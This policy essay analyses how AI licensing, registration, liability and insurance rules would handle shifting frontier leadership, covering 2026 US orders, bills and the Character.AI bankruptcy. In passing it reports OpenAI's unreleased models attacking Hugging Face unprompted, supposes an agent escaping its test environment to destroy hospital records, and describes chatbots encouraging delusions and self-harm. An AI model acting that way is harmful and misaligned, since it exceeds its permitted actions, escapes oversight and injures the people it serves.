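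The bill has useful provisions for a developer that fails or is sold. A large private developer must disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and must update its registration by the date it transfers a frontier model to a new owner. Because the tests cover 36 months, a company can remain a large developer for up to three years after its sales collapse. If another company buys the whole developer, the bill adds the revenue and spending of affiliates, so a laboratory without sales could move to the highest tier. However, the definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it could exclude a parent company that owns the laboratory directly. Congress could fix this by adding the words "directly or" before that phrase.

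The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that bought only the weights of a bankrupt laboratory's best model, and ran the model without training it further, might therefore have no duties under the bill.

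## Licensing and government approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without permission, and officials could stop it only after identifying an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing law would require any developer to bring its model to officials for approval before release, so they would not have to find the dangerous model themselves. Congress has not passed such a law, but in June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

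### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license any AI project above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. He also said new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent licensing body. Companies would have needed a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

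GPT-4 was once the best model in the world, but by the end of 2024 anyone could download a better one, DeepSeek-V3. A law that kept GPT-4 as its standard would soon have required licences for models well behind the frontier.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) restated the case for licensing that they and many co-authors had made more fully in July 2023. They accepted that laws on the use of AI can deal with many harms, but pointed out that if a report under President Biden's executive order had revealed a dangerous model, officials might have had no clear power to stop its release. They proposed a regulator that would license the release, and possibly the development, of frontier models.

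For the riskiest models, the developer would have to present a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. The regulator would examine the evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable, as regulators do for drugs and aircraft. Anderljung and Korinek rejected letting companies sell a model unless officials prove it unsafe, because companies know far more about the technology than officials do. Their reasoning applies even more when an unfamiliar developer leads. A company that finds a new way to train models would have to explain the method and its dangers, so officials would not need to have foreseen it.

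A single approval can't permanently establish that a model is safe. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered that asking it to think step by step made it reason better. Anderljung and Korinek therefore wanted companies and regulators to keep evaluating models after release.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Biometric Update, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a covered model, even as open source, unless they took part in the government's tests. They would not need a good result, so the bill is closer to compulsory testing than to a full licence. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which a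 company with tens of billions in revenue could afford, although Biometric Update expects the penalty to deter even the largest companies.

The bill's definition would be very hard to update. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and go to the president like an ordinary bill. If the secretary concluded that a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1, was dangerous, the department could not require the developer to submit it until Congress acted.

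The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences. The bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for options "including potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive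 Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

These periods are long compared with how long AI companies stay in the lead. The median company to lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index held first place for 84 days, so a 90-day review could have outlasted its lead. Even 30 days is longer than either of Google's two leads.

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials must develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. Designating models by capability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, since a model that was good enough at hacking could qualify however little compute its developer had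 used to train it.

The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, a company can't check its own model against them. It can find out whether the model qualifies only by asking the government, which the order doesn't require it to do. Developers that already talk to officials will know to ask, but a new laboratory may not.

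The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework "with AI developers" but didn't name any. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Without the text, a company that wasn't in the talks can't tell what its competitors agreed to or how they influenced the criteria.

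The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The government soon went further than the order.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened against both companies' models before the voluntary framework was ready.

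| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which takes first place on the Capabilities Index |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ends public access to them |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
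| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department didn't need that section to act against Anthropic, because its power over exports comes from other laws, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, agreed to start with a limited preview, and told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. The clearance came 12 days later.

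The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls this "de facto licensing". No single step requires a licence, but a company that has seen the government remove a competitor's models will hesitate to refuse a request. This plausibly explains OpenAI's decision. But The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that fears about cyberattacks lay behind both interventions, so OpenAI might have agreed without the threat.

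The think tank concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. Its main objection is to secret decisions without clear limits. The Defense Department has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February and has sought to designate the company a supply-chain risk, so restrictions on Anthropic's models can look like retaliation even if they are justified. The think tank also warns that a president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party's national committee early access before an election.

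Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In the two interventions, neither company could have looked up the standard its model had to meet, though "regularly" may be too strong a word for two cases.

Case-by-case approval has no threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by training a slightly smaller model. How officials treat a new leader depends instead on whether they have noticed the company and what they think of it.

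### Bills in Congress

In July, news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face led more lawmakers to call for mandatory testing before release, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*. Senate negotiators, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were considering letting the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike a licence, this power would let a developer release a model unless the government objected. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and that the negotiators disagreed over who should test them.

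In September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require independent monitors inside all AI companies. His MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release. By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart".

According to Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would ensure oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Those are two different standards, and the legal definition has to use one or combine them. If the bill covered only the most advanced models, it would have the same gap as the EU's definition. A model well behind the leaders, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, could then be released without approval, however dangerous it was.

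Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would put government testers inside AI companies, set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities may grow. It would back these measures with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The announcement refers to "frontier labs" without giving a threshold. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the final definition could include laboratories without revenue.

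Embedded testers could see a model during development, so they would be useful even if the leading developer kept its best model for its own research instead of releasing it. However, the government would first have to know that the company belonged on the list of companies that get testers.

A limit on the growth of capabilities requires an accepted way to measure them, and precise measurement is difficult. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% interval for a top model is about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress at the frontier. A company just over the limit could reasonably argue that the measurement was wrong.

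The choice of baseline would also affect who could enter the market. If the limit applied to each company's own progress, a new company that caught up with the leaders in one release might break it, even though its model could do nothing that existing models couldn't. Measuring progress from the best score by any company would avoid this problem, but competitors would then share a single allowance, and officials would need a rule for who could use it first.

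Most of the SAFE measures would start after an 18-month delay. If Congress had passed such a law when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the measures would not have started until February 2027. By November 2026, the best score on the index had already risen from 150 to 174. The delay would give the government time to hire testers, but Congress should let officials revise the definition of covered developers in that time. Otherwise, the list could be out of date by the time the measures start.

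### How licensing copes when the lead moves

Licensing works well when the lead passes between known developers. Each application covers a particular model, so Google would need approval for its next model whether the company ranked first or fourth. But a slow review could change who leads the market, particularly if officials took 12 days to review one company's model and three months to review another's.

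A mandatory licence would also cover a new company from its first release, before it had any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have to apply before selling its first model. But it would not need a release licence if it used the model only for its own research, and models can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

Licensing development as well as release would cover this case, but officials would have to judge a training run before anyone knew what the model could do. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead treats internal use as deployment that must meet the same safety standards. It would also require quarterly reports on how far a company has automated its own AI research, and reports of important changes within four business days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes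 a framework from the same group that would give the government a closer look at this research.

A licensing requirement based on a compute threshold, like the one in the 2025 bill, would miss a capable model trained with a method that needs less compute. A requirement based on a capability test would cover that model, but the developer might not know it had to apply until someone ran the test. A law could combine the two by requiring tests for models above a low compute threshold and licences only for those whose results show dangerous capabilities.

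The government's control over open-weight models depends on where the developer is based. For an American developer, approval before release is more useful than any later measure, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The 2025 bill rightly includes open-source releases. But a Chinese company with no presence in the United States could publish its weights without applying for approval.

Chinese models follow American ones closely, so refusing a licence to an American model might delay a dangerous ability by about seven months rather than prevent it. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to fix software before the public had access. Once a foreign equivalent is available, continuing to refuse the licence does much less for safety, and the American developer loses customers.

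When a leading developer fails or another company buys it, a licensing law could require the new owner to apply for a licence before using the model. This would cover a company that bought only a bankrupt laboratory's weights, a buyer the FRONTIER Act might miss. Cancelling the failed company's licence would not be enough, because someone would still have to keep the weights secure while the courts dealt with its debts.

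### The testing agency's workload

An approval system also needs enough testers. Suppose an agency has two teams, and each takes 30 days to review a model. In a year they can review

2 × 365 ÷ 30 ≈ 24 models.

If ten developers each want to release four models a year and the agency can review only 24 of the 40, 16 are left unreviewed. If the law forbids release without approval, those models have to wait, and the backlog grows by 16 every year. If the law allows release after a deadline, the developers can sell them without a review.

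The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, to assess every frontier model before release. The office could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if the office had the staff and tools to finish its assessments on time.

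An agency without enough testers would probably start with the best-known companies. If it had a deadline, the models it didn't test in time would tend to come from new entrants. If models couldn't be released without approval, new entrants would tend to wait longest. The agency could reduce this bias by using a short screening test to decide which models to examine first, regardless of which company made them.

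### Regulatory capture and barriers to entry

Regulatory capture happens when the companies a regulator oversees steer it towards their own interests. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this because it keeps anyone without a licence out of the market. If today's leading developers help write the licensing criteria, they could make it harder for another company to replace them.

Even fair criteria can favour large companies if applying is expensive. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, security and staff, whatever the size of the applicant. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A start-up may also have to pay its staff for months before it can sell anything. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledged that burdens on frontier developers could concentrate the market, though they expected the rules to apply only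 to a handful of well-funded companies.

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to restrict models that were too dangerous, but they disagreed about how much power governments should have.

| Author | Model for the new body | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
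| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | US aviation regulator | A federal agency could block a release |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Self-regulatory body for US stockbrokers | Industry would fund it, government would oversee it, and reviews would start as voluntary |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International nuclear agency | Countries would use access to models and markets as leverage |

The Next Web reports criticism that heavy certification would entrench these companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and contacts in Washington to handle it. That would be true even if they all sincerely wanted safer AI. A proposal from a company with an interest in the outcome can still be good, but legislators should check how it would affect competitors that don't exist yet.

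The events of 2026 are clearer evidence that companies weaken rules than that they use them to exclude competitors. After executives objected to the May order, the maximum review fell from 90 days to 30, which helped new companies as well as established ones. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's public plan had called for an agency that could block releases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it.

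Criteria can also favour established companies by accident. Officials design their tests using the models they have, which come mostly from companies that already work with them. Those tests may be less accurate for a model with a different design. The 2026 order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some companies could learn much more than others about what the government looks for.

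### Neutral criteria and exemptions for small developers

Publishing the criteria would remove some of this advantage, because a new company would then know what it had to show. The government could publish the abilities it tests for, the test results that would require a safeguard, and the deadline for a decision, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

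Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders in September to let government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. The organisation's blueprint lets developers advise on those standards because they have the deepest technical expertise, but it requires the regulator to use independent research and make its own judgment. This would make it harder for one company to write the rules. The largest developers would still have the most evidence to offer, so the regulator would need good researchers of its own.

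Courts can limit favouritism as well. An emergency order under the blueprint would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction and possibly a congressional power to overturn it. Disclosure would probably help small companies more than the right to sue, since a start-up can't easily pay for a long case while its product is off the market.

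Exempting small developers deals with cost directly. The blueprint would cover a developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Neither threshold depends on revenue, so a company with none, such as Safe Superintelligence, could still be covered. But a start-up with a model like R1 would be exempt.

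Such an exemption is safe only as long as small developers can't build dangerous models. The blueprint acknowledges that compute becomes a worse proxy as methods improve, so it tells the regulator to review and adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. This is better than the arrangement in the 2025 bill, which would require a joint resolution for each change.

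Another option is to help small developers comply. Anderljung and Korinek suggested that governments subsidise them, for example with shared computing resources, and use antitrust law against companies that abuse their market power. A government could also pay for a company's first application. At $20 million each, five new applicants a year would cost $100 million. This would help keep the market open without exempting small companies' dangerous models from review.

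### Registration as a lighter gate

Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for frontier models in July 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, which tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass a test or meet a standard. Hadfield compares the registry with the registration of cars, pesticides and securities, and notes that China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

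They suggested an initial threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, and expected it to change. They meant it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, which is not necessarily where danger begins. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's compute would have missed R1, but registration, like the reports under the 2023 order, requires little work from developers, so a legislature could set a much lower threshold for it.

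Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work in the country. This would make registration easier to enforce against foreign developers than a ban on unapproved releases. A Chinese company might ignore an American fine, but it would lose American business customers if those customers faced penalties for using an unregistered model.

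The government could also suspend a model's registration, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield gives the example of one developer disclosing a dangerous ability that others have not yet tested for. Officials could then halt similar models quickly, though customers' software might have to check a model's status before each use.

If the government can suspend a developer's registration, registration works like a licence that every applicant receives automatically and the government can withdraw. New companies would not have to wait for approval, so the barrier to entry would be much lower than under licensing. But a president could suspend a competitor's registration as unfairly as deny it a licence, so the law would need to state the grounds for suspension and let a court review the decision.

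Open-weight models are hard to control through registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only for itself should have to check that the model is registered. Criminals with a copy would not check, and suspending the registration would not remove the model from their computers. The law could require American developers to register a model 30 days before publishing its weights, and allow publication unless officials objected and gave reasons. A new company would then know its maximum wait if officials did not object, and the government could act before the first download.

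## Liability for harm

Unlike licensing and registration, liability doesn't require officials to define in advance which models a developer must submit. People who suffer harm can sue whoever caused it, including an unknown laboratory with no revenue that has just taken the lead. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only up to the amount it could pay, so liability works much less well when the new leader has few assets.

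### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer's test environment and destroys a hospital's records. To win a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. It might argue that a careful developer would have run the test without an internet connection.

What counts as reasonable care can change without a new statute. In 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few other tugs carried them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lack it too.

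Product liability concerns the product more than its maker's conduct. A claimant can argue that the product had a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In design cases, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful. Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

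Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so the hospital only has to prove that the agent caused the damage. US courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts should also apply it to training and deploying advanced AI systems whose behaviour developers can't reliably predict or control. A court might disagree, since most uses of AI don't resemble blasting.

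### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

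The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly address catastrophes, so they would be little help when chatbots encourage delusions. The attorneys general didn't need a law written for that harm, because a company that misleads customers about safety can break consumer law whatever it sells. A competitor that made the same promises about a similar chatbot would risk the same suit, regardless of its rank among developers.

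In the best-known private case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence, any of which could succeed even if the others failed. OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

OpenAI could pay a large damages award. According to Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Revenue isn't profit, but a company of that size can usually raise money, and it has a valuable business to protect. It therefore has a strong reason to make its product safer before more people sue.

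### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that play celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched the company in 2021, and investors later valued it at $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company agreed to settle five cases early in 2026, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google, which Garcia had also sued, joined the settlement.

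On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes, but it had also never been profitable. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites reports that the company spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company might well have failed even if nobody had sued it.

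A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and Character.AI asked the court to restate that freeze worldwide, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). Government agencies can generally still enforce safety and consumer laws, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. The company then sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to the court notice in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

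Smirks and Pangs, the buyer of the chatbot platform, signed a contract in November that required the court to find it not liable for "any user interactions" that took place before the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. If the court agrees, someone the chatbot harmed in 2025 can't sue the company that now runs it, and can only seek a share of whatever the old company has left.

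That is unlikely to be much. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the larger bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney had paid $7.5 million of its price before the bankruptcy, so the two sales would bring in about

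$24.7 million + $12.5 million = $37.2 million

in new cash. Secured lenders and the costs of the case generally come first. People with injury claims then share the rest with other unsecured creditors, whose largest members include the states of Pennsylvania and Kentucky. If $20 million remained for $200 million in valid claims, each claimant would get ten cents on the dollar. Any part of the five settlements that the company still owed on 12 October would normally join the same queue, although insurance or a co-defendant such as Google might cover it.

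The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company proposed to treat the lawsuits, so in early December, plaintiffs without a settlement still did not know what, if anything, they would recover.

Other victims may not know they need to file a claim. Character.AI said that its roughly 163 million current and past users were not creditors, and that even emailing them would cost too much. It planned to notify them through blog posts and links on its platform. In General Motors' bankruptcy, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale order could not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had not properly notified the car owners. Character.AI's users might make a similar argument, but the ruling does not bind the Delaware court, which is in a different region.

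The lawsuits had some deterrent effect. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots, and the legal threat lowered the price investors could get for the business. A bank approached about 28 potential partners and buyers and received one proposal, which the company couldn't use. According to a court declaration quoted in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), this was because "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great".

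But Google had rehired both founders in 2024, two months before Garcia sued, in a deal that reportedly included $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology. Much of that money went to shareholders. The chief executive who took over in 2025 left for Disney a month before the bankruptcy. So by the time the company failed, the people who had made the important decisions and the investors who had backed them had much less to lose.

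*Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a notice in which Oregon and other states asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. The company says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18. That may prevent future harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

### When the developer can't pay

Suppose a developer has $100 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. It is judgment-proof, since it couldn't pay for the accident. The expected harm is

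0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million,

but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million.

Removing this risk would be worth up to $10 million, but the developer has a financial reason to spend only $1 million. Fines, including those under the FRONTIER Act, have the same weakness.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He found that strict liability can give a poor company a weaker incentive to take precautions than negligence does. The next table shows three options for the same developer, on the assumption that a court would regard only full precautions as reasonable care.

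| Precautions | Cost | Chance of harm | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Partial | $0.4 million | 0.4% | $4.4 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Full | $0.7 million | 0.3% | $3.7 million | $1 million | $0.7 million |

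Full precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose partial ones, because it pays for any accident however careful it was, and partial precautions give it the lowest expected cost, $0.8 million. Under negligence, the developer isn't liable if it takes full precautions, so it takes them. Negligence loses this advantage if the court can't tell what reasonable care is, which is likely when a developer uses a method nobody else has tried. Strict liability still makes sense for rich developers, but legislators shouldn't expect it to make poor ones take full precautions.

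The problem gets worse as the developer gets smaller or the harm gets larger. The next table shows the share of the harm that each of three companies could pay for.

| What the developer can pay | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| $7 billion | 100% | 0.7% |
| $500 billion | 100% | 50% |

California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, so a small start-up couldn't pay the damages for any catastrophe that meets the law's financial threshold. Safe Superintelligence has at most the $7 billion it has raised, which could cover a $1 billion accident but not a much larger one. Even the richest technology companies couldn't compensate for a global pandemic, and a bad enough disaster might leave no working court to hear a lawsuit.

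A new entrant also tends to have less to lose than an established company, which may lose billions of dollars in sales of other products if it causes a scandal. A start-up's investors can lose only what they put in, but they could make many times that amount if a risky model beats the competition. Liability would work about as well with Google in the lead as with OpenAI, but it would work less well if a small start-up overtook both, because the developer with the most capable model would then have the least to lose.

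### Proving what caused the harm

Even against a rich defendant, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is difficult when the person harmed had other troubles before using a chatbot. OpenAI's reply to the Raines relied partly on evidence that Adam's suicidal thoughts had begun before he used ChatGPT. Saved conversations help both sides, because a jury can read what the chatbot wrote.

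A catastrophe may leave much less evidence. Suppose a terrorist uses three AI models, a search engine and several textbooks to make a pathogen. Relatives of the victims sue the developer of one model, which replies that either of the others would have given the same help. This defence becomes more plausible as more developers catch up with the leader. Nine companies matched GPT-5 within about a year, so a claimant could rarely prove that an attacker needed that model. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime broke the link between its conduct and the deaths, but this defence is weaker if the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

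Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual rule. In 1980 California's highest court heard a case about a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. Women whose mothers had taken it developed cancer decades later and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. AI models are less alike than those pills, so a court might refuse to apply the same approach to them. Market share would also be a poor measure of risk, since a new model with few customers may be the most dangerous.

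### Open-weight and foreign developers

With an open-weight model, the claimant may have no record of its use. A criminal can remove the model's safeguards, run it on a private computer and delete the conversations. Even if investigators recover a copy of the model, the original developer can blame whoever modified it, a person the claimant may never find.

Making the original developer pay for all harm from modified copies would solve the identification problem, but it would make releasing any capable model very risky. Many researchers and small businesses depend on such releases. A fairer rule would hold the developer responsible only for harm from modifications it should have expected. For example, if anyone could remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon for $200, the developer should have assumed that someone would. This rule would give developers a reason to test for easy modifications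 before release, though only if they have enough money to lose in a lawsuit.

US judgments against foreign developers can be hard to enforce. A US court can hear a case against a foreign company that deliberately sells to Americans. But if the company has no American assets, the claimant must ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages.

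American courts have jurisdiction over an American company that builds a product on a Chinese model, so liability would at least encourage the company to check the model first. The company can test what the model does, but it can't see how the developer trained it.

### New liability laws in the US and EU

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether an AI system is a product by defining it as one in federal law. Individuals, states and the US attorney general could sue a developer over an unsafe design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. A business that used the system could have the same liability as the developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers, which would make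 it easier to sue a company such as DeepSeek but not to collect any damages.

The bill has no compute or revenue threshold, so it would cover the start-up that copies DeepSeek's methods and falls outside every frontier law in the three states. But if the start-up had no money, its victims could sue and would recover little.

The SAFE AI Act, a November 2026 House proposal, includes a liability rule for unintended model actions. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody at the company had told them to. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that it had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the attack. A rule that made developers liable for their models' actions regardless of intention would remove much of that argument. The final text should state whether a careful developer can avoid liability. If the rule applied only to "frontier labs", a court would first have to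 decide whether the defendant was one, which ordinary tort law doesn't require.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software and AI systems, including those used through the cloud. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the developer was careless. Businesses can't claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

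The directive deals with several of the difficulties above:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, among others.
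- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model would. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business is liable for the software's defects, so an injured person still has someone to sue.

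A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A developer that has newly taken the lead with an unfamiliar training method might have the best chance of using this defence, because nobody would have studied the method's dangers.

The directive applies to defendants of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that victims are compensated if the defendant is insolvent. It lets each EU country decide whether to set up a compensation scheme for those victims, preferably without using public money.

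### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a small developer behave as if it could pay for the harm it risked causing. Suppose the company with $100 million had to buy $1 billion of cover. With no precautions, an insurer would expect to pay $10 million and would charge at least that much. Full precautions would cost the company $0.7 million, but they would cut the expected harm to $3 million and save it about $7 million in premiums.

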